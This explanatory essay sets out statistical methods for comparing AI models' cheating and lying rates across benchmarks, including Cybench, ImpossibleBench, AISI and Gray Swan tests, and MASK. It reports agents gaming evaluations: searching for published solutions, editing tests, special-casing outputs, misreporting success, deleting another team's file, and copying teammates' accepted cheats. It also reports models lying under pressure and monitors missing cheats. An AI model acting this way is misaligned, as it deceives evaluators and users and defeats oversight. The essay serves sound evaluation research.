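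Even if the reference models' results agree, the assumption may not hold for A and B. A developer may have spent months fixing its model's failures on its own private test, so that model could do unusually well on the test even if it is equally hard for every outside model.

### When each developer's analysis favours its own model

Two honest analyses of the same data can favour opposite sides. Fang and He (2025), in *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons*, explain how this happens when drug companies adjust for differences between their trials. In a hypothetical example with two groups of patients, the survival rates are:

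| | Placebo or standard drug | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Drug A is better for group 1 and drug B is better for group 2. A third of the patients in A's trial belong to group 1, compared with two thirds in B's. Each company has full data on its own trial but only summaries of the other, so it reweights its own patients to match the mix in the other trial. A's maker therefore compares the drugs on mostly group 1 patients and finds A better by 0.42 logits, while B's maker compares them on mostly group 2 patients and finds B better by 0.40 logits. On an even mix, 55% of patients survive with either drug.

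Fang and He, who work for the drug company AbbVie, propose that a third party choose one population for both analyses. In one version, the companies send the third party their patients' characteristics but not the outcomes. The third party calculates the overlap weights and sends each company the weights for its own patients, which the company then uses to analyse its own trial.

Two AI developers could do something similar with private tests. Each would describe its scenarios to an outside body, including details such as the type of harm and the number of turns, but would not share the prompts or results. The outside body would set the mix of scenarios before anyone saw a comparison. Both developers would need to run a common reference model. The outside body would have to trust their descriptions or inspect a sample of the scenarios.

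### What AI testers can rerun

A patient is treated for a given heart attack at one hospital, so nobody can observe what would have happened at another. But AI testers who have both models and both sets of scenarios can run each model on both sets, so they don't need weighting, extrapolation or a reference model.

A tester can't rerun a model that its developer has retired, so the model's saved responses are like old hospital records. If the scenarios survive, and the new model hasn't trained on them, a tester can run the new model on the same scenarios and regrade both sets of responses with one judge. If the developer keeps the scenarios private, an outside tester needs a third model that has results on the old test and can still take the new one.

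## Cheating and lying rates when models do not get the same chances

Two models tested on the same scenarios don't always get the same chances to cheat or lie. An agent that can solve a task honestly has little reason to cheat on it, and a chatbot that has no belief about a fact can't lie about it. Cheating and lying rates therefore depend partly on what a model can do and what it knows. Testers also count cheating in different ways, so two published rates for the same model can be far apart.

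### Five published cheating rates

Three well-known cheating rates come from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a secret string called a flag. People have posted solutions to many of the puzzles online, so an agent with internet access can look them up. NIST searched its old test logs and found that at least 0.3% contained a solution obtained by cheating. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Model Cheats* that the Meerkat study found 16 such cases among 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. In their own study, for the security company Dreadnode, they ran 22 models on 23 of the puzzles and found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 successful runs, or 37.1%.

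The other two organisations used their own tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers attempts to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tests. Rates for its five models range from 7.8% to 14.1% (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan tests agents on ordinary tasks, and its rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

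| Organisation | Tasks | What counts | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 40 Cybench puzzles | Solutions due to cheating | All logs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Cybench puzzles | Solutions due to cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode | 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles | Passes with any sign of cheating | Passes | 37.1% |
| AISI | Its own cybersecurity tests | Attempts to cheat | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1%, by model |
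| Gray Swan | 25 private scenarios | Runs in which the agent cheated | All runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |

Part of the gap between 0.3% and 37.1% comes from how cheating was counted. The 37.1% is based on 506 runs without any instruction against cheating. Models tried to cheat in 167 of these runs and passed in 78 of those. Dividing the 78 by all runs, as NIST did, would give 15.4% (78 of 506). Counting every attempt, as AISI did, would give 33.0% (167 of 506).

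Even 15.4% is about 50 times NIST's rate, for several possible reasons. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models, gave them a web search tool, and counted a search for a puzzle's published solution as cheating even if it found nothing. NIST's agents had to reach the internet through general coding tools. NIST's figure is also based on only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI, the part of NIST that ran the search, warns that its logs came from different models with different numbers of runs, and that its counts are not absolute claims about any model. It found many more failed attempts than successful ones, but it included guessing the flag among the failed attempts, which the Dreadnode study did not treat as cheating.

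Three models took both the Dreadnode and AISI tests, so they can link the two in the way a reference model does:

| Model | Attempts, Dreadnode (no instruction) | Attempts, AISI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 11.4% |

GPT-5.4 had a higher cheating rate than GPT-5.5 in both Dreadnode's and AISI's tests. But comparing GPT-5.5's rate from Dreadnode (21.7%) with GPT-5.4's from AISI (14.1%) would make GPT-5.5 appear to cheat more.

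### Dividing by passes or by runs

A cheating rate per pass can make a weak model look worse than a strong one that cheats more often. For example, a weak model might solve 10% of tasks honestly and pass another 5% by cheating, while a strong model solves 60% honestly and passes another 10% by cheating. The strong model cheats twice as often, but cheating accounts for only 14% of its passes (10 of 70), compared with 33% of the weak model's (5 of 15).

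In the Dreadnode results, GPT-5.4 Mini passed two of the 23 puzzles and cheated on one of those two, or 50% of its passes. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 19 and cheated on eight, or 42%. Mini's rate is higher, but it means almost nothing because it comes from two passes. Opus tried to cheat on more puzzles, ten to Mini's five. Each model attempted each puzzle once, and Kouremetis and colleagues advise against reading anything into differences of four puzzles or fewer, so this gap of five is just large enough to take seriously.

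Dividing by passes is useful for judging a capability score. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but only two without cheating, so its raw score was five times its score without cheating. Cheating attempts per run are better for estimating how often a user with similar tasks would run into cheating.

Successful cheats per run are harder to interpret because they combine willingness to cheat with skill at it. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cheat on 12 puzzles and passed one of them, while Claude Opus 4.8 tried on 15 and passed 11. Opus therefore cheated successfully 11 times as often as Haiku, though it tried only a quarter more often.

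### When a model has a reason to cheat

When two models are given the same tasks, the one that can solve fewer of them has more reason to cheat. Suppose both models never cheat on tasks they can solve and cheat on half of those they can't. If one can solve 80% of the tasks and the other 20%, they will cheat in 10% and 40% of runs. The weaker model cheats four times as often only because it gets stuck four times as often.

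The Dreadnode study suggests that being stuck makes models much more likely to try to cheat. With no instruction against cheating, models tried to cheat in 81 of 110 runs (74%) on five puzzles that none of them solved honestly. They tried in three of 66 runs (5%) on the three puzzles with the most honest solutions. In one run on another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on legitimate approaches before it searched for a published solution.

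The direction of causation is not entirely clear, because a model that looks up the answer early can no longer solve the puzzle honestly. When the researchers told models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, the models honestly solved two of those five puzzles, nine times in total.

Some models also cheat when they don't need to. Under a milder instruction not to cheat, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 puzzles honestly and failed the other three. Without the instruction, it had tried to cheat on 15, so at least 12 of those were puzzles it could solve. DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed no puzzles without the instruction, yet it never tried to cheat. A model's ability affects how often it has a reason to cheat, but doesn't determine whether it then cheats.

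AISI found no clear trend between capability and attempts to cheat. But if more capable models get stuck less often, the rate of attempts could stay flat across all runs while rising among the runs in which models get stuck.

Models can also cheat only when there is a way to cheat on the task. NIST used the same counting rule for CVE-Bench, where agents attack a server through a known software flaw, and found a cheating rate of 4.8%, or 16 times its Cybench rate. Agents could pass some tasks by just overwhelming the server, and several models found this method.

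In ordinary use, most tasks may give an agent little reason to misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. An agent can hide a failure only when something has gone wrong, so the rate among sessions with a failure would be higher. Two companies' agents could have different rates per session only because one company's customers set harder tasks.

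### Comparing models where both are stuck

Statisticians can make comparisons like this with *principal stratification*, a method Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002. A standard example is a trial that compares quality of life after two treatments when some patients die. The method compares the treatments only among patients who would survive whichever treatment they received. Comparing all the survivors of each treatment would be misleading, because the better treatment may keep alive very sick patients who would have died under the other one.

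For cheating, the equivalent is to sort tasks by whether each model *would* solve them if cheating were impossible, and then compare the models only on tasks where both would be in the same position. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| Who could solve the task honestly | Tasks | Model U cheats | Model W cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Only U | 40 | 0 | 24 (60%) |
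| Neither model | 30 | 15 (50%) | 12 (40%) |
| All tasks | 100 | 15% | 36% |

W cheats more than twice as often as U over all the tasks, but U cheats more on the 30 tasks that neither can solve. A tester who tries to correct for ability by counting only the tasks that each model can't solve will get nearly equal rates, 50% for U (15 of 30) and 51% for W (36 of 70), because W's 70 tasks include 40 that U can solve and on which W was especially likely to cheat.

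The rate over all tasks is the right one for a customer who plans to use a model on this mix of work, since that customer doesn't care why W cheats more. The rate on the 30 shared tasks is better evidence about how the models would behave on work too hard for both.

Medical statisticians have to rely on assumptions to sort patients in this way, but AI testers can run each model again with the internet disconnected and other shortcuts removed to see which tasks it solves. They need several runs per task, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. They also have to decide what to do with tasks that a model solves about half the time.

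Ranking many models this way is difficult because each pair has its own set of tasks that neither can solve, and with 22 models there are 231 pairs. A ranking could also be circular, with U worse than W, W worse than a third model, and the third worse than U. Testers could avoid this by using only tasks that none of the models can solve, but there may be very few such tasks. In the Dreadnode study, only two puzzles had no honest solution under any instruction. Without an instruction, models tried to cheat in 33 of the 44 runs on those two puzzles, but two puzzles are far too few to rank the models.

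### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

Testers can also create such tasks deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a function that should return 2 would have to return 3 to pass. Agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they could normally pass only by cheating.

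Each task had two versions, one with a single wrong expected value and one with a pair of contradictory tests. On the 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with a wrong value and 54% of those with a contradiction. To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the tests on the original correct solution and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task that either one passed.

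This design removes the difference in need, because an honest solution is out of reach for every model. It also makes cheating easy to detect. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4 noticed only 57% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks, whereas the pass rate needs no monitor. (An honest pass is just about possible. When the researchers hid the tests, a few solutions still passed, mostly because they were general enough to allow for unexpected tests.)

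The models still differ in their ability to cheat. An attempt to cheat counts only if it passes the tests, so a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier, and suggested that even a shortcut can require some understanding of the code. More capable models generally had higher cheating rates, perhaps partly because they are better at cheating. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7.

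The shortcuts available in a test also affect some models' cheating rates more than others'. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that counted its own calls and changed its answer. Making the tests read-only therefore had an especially strong effect on Opus 4.1. The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. In the Dreadnode study, Anthropic's models had the highest average rate of attempts without an instruction (44.2%), and nearly all of these attempts involved searching the web. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks without internet access, and the newest Claude models in that study had a rate of 0%. The two studies covered different Claude models, but the lack of web search alone could explain much of the gap.

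*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in existing tasks. Every model then has the same known shortcuts available, and a program can check whether a model used them. Unlike ImpossibleBench, it doesn't give models an equal need to cheat if some can complete the tasks honestly and others can't.

ImpossibleBench measures how often a model succeeds in cheating when honest success is impossible. Its rates don't show how often the model would cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have honest solutions, and they may not even carry over to other impossible tasks. GPT-5's rate was 76% on SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% on equivalent impossible versions of short programming problems, although the researchers also used simpler agent software for the short problems.

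### How instructions change the ranking

Kouremetis and colleagues ran every model under three conditions. In the first, they gave no instruction about cheating. The standard instruction told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe one listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. Attempts to cheat fell from 33.0% of runs to 18.6% and then 8.5%, but models responded very differently:

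| Puzzles on which the model tried to cheat, out of 23 | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | invalid run | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Opus 4.8 had the most attempts of all 22 models without an instruction and none under the severe one. Under the standard instruction, it made attempts on two puzzles instead of 15, while Gemini 3 Flash made them on 16 instead of seven, so their order reversed. Gemini's increase may be a fluke, since its sessions in that condition were unusually long and the increase wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the order would have reversed even if Gemini had stayed at seven.

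A few other models also cheated slightly more when told not to. Kouremetis (2026) says in the blog version of *Every Model Cheats* that the instructions backfired for four models, but the full paper finds that the increases can't be distinguished from chance.

The first condition may not measure cheating at all. The researchers gave the agents a web search tool and no rule against looking up solutions, and 161 of the 167 attempts involved web search. AISI counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. A model with a high rate without an instruction may be reading unstated rules loosely, but one with a high rate under the severe instruction is breaking stated rules. Grok 4.20's rate was high in both conditions, while Opus 4.8's was high only without an instruction.

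ImpossibleBench gives similar results. On its short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under two loosely worded prompts. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop if they found a faulty test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated at similar rates at first, 54% and 50%. When the researchers let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9% while Opus's fell much less, so the option changed which model looked better.

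What an agent has seen earlier can affect its behaviour as much as its instructions do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. We would therefore learn little about two models by comparing one tested alone with the other tested in a team.

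### Which differences in cheating hold up

Comparisons between two models are safest when both faced the same tasks under the same instructions and the gap is large. Under Dreadnode's severe instruction, Grok 4.20 tried to cheat on ten puzzles and Opus 4.8 on none, which is good evidence that Grok is more likely to break explicit rules on puzzles like these. Smaller gaps need more caution because, with 231 possible pairs of models, about a dozen would differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A reader who picks out the most striking pairs will probably include some of these chance differences.

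AISI's rates come from 475 runs for each model. GPT-5.4's 14.1% is 6.3 points above Claude Mythos Preview's 7.8%, with a standard error of about 2 points if the runs are independent. Repeated runs on the same task would make the true error larger. The three OpenAI models, at 11.4% to 14.1%, are too close to rank. AISI describes all its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating. The monitor may also miss more from one model than from another.

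We can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat more often than Mythos Preview on these tests, but not that it is more inclined to cheat when stuck. Suppose GPT-5.4 was stuck in 40% of its runs and Mythos Preview in 20%, and neither tried to cheat otherwise. Mythos Preview would then have a slightly higher cheating rate when stuck, at 39% compared with 35% for GPT-5.4.

Gray Swan's comparison has the advantage of running every model repeatedly on the same 25 scenarios, which are set in 11 environments. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Repeated runs make each model's rate on these scenarios more precise, but with only 25 scenarios, each can add up to four percentage points to the average. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could come from occasional cheating across all the scenarios or from cheating on every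 run of two. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) is much too small to support a claim about other tasks.

The 62-point gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly shows that Flash cheats more on tasks of this kind. Even if each model always behaved the same way within a scenario, which is the worst case for precision, the standard error would be about 10 points. Treating the 11 environments as the independent units would raise it to about 15. Gray Swan would need to run Flash with the shortcuts removed to find out whether it cheats because it can't complete the tasks honestly.

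### Lying about what a model believes

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. Many tests of honesty only check whether a model's answers are true, which favours models that know more. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from knowledge by first establishing what each model believes.

Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, which creates an incentive to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement. Separately, they ask about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they usually add two indirect questions. If the model answers consistently, the researchers treat that answer as its belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, even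 if the belief is wrong.

If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief. The example then can't count as a lie, but it stays in the denominator of the lie rate. A model with very little knowledge therefore gets a low lie rate almost automatically. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the study, 13.1%, and held correct beliefs in only 23% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and held correct beliefs in 82%.

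| | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | 13.1% | 26.6% | 63.0% |
| Was explicitly honest | 13.9% | 47.6% | 14.2% |
| Evaded the question or had no belief | 73.0% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Possible lie rate where the model had a belief | 13% to 49% | 27% to 36% | 63% to 82% |

The last row gives bounds because the published totals combine evasion with having no belief. If Llama had a belief in every example, its lie rate would be 13.1%. If it had no belief in the 73% of examples in the third row, its lie rate would be 13.1% out of the remaining 27.0%, or 49%. Claude's range falls inside Llama's, so the totals don't show which of them lies more often when it has a belief to contradict.

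In Ren and colleagues' main analysis, models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The correlation was weaker when the researchers left out examples for which a model had no belief, so part of the original pattern came from small models having fewer beliefs to contradict. The researchers suggest that larger models tend to lie about the extra facts they know.

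The exclusions solve one problem, but they also mean that each model is scored on a different set of examples. A small model probably has stable beliefs mostly about well-known facts, while a large one also has them about obscure facts. If models lie more readily about obscure facts, the large model will look less honest even if the two behave identically on the facts they both know.

The fairest comparison uses only the examples in which *both* models have a belief. This is principal stratification again, but here testers can identify these examples directly, because they use neutral questions to measure belief separately from the response to pressure. The two models don't need to hold the same belief, since testers judge each model against its own.

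The published totals show that Grok 2 lied more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the examples where both models had a belief. Grok lied in 63.0% of all examples, and Claude had no belief in at most 25.8%. Even if Grok lied in every example where Claude had no belief, that leaves at least 63.0 − 25.8 = 37.2% of all examples where Grok lied and both had a belief. Claude lied in only 26.6% of all examples, so it can't have lied in more than that where both had a belief. With 1,500 examples, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

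The same calculation can't show whether GPT-4o, which lied in 44.5% of examples, lied more often than Claude on the shared examples. Its minimum rate on those examples is 18.7%, below Claude's maximum of 26.6%. Llama 3.1 405B, at 28.0%, is too close to Claude to rank even on the full set. The researchers could compare GPT-4o with Claude using their saved results, by counting lies only in examples where both models had a belief.
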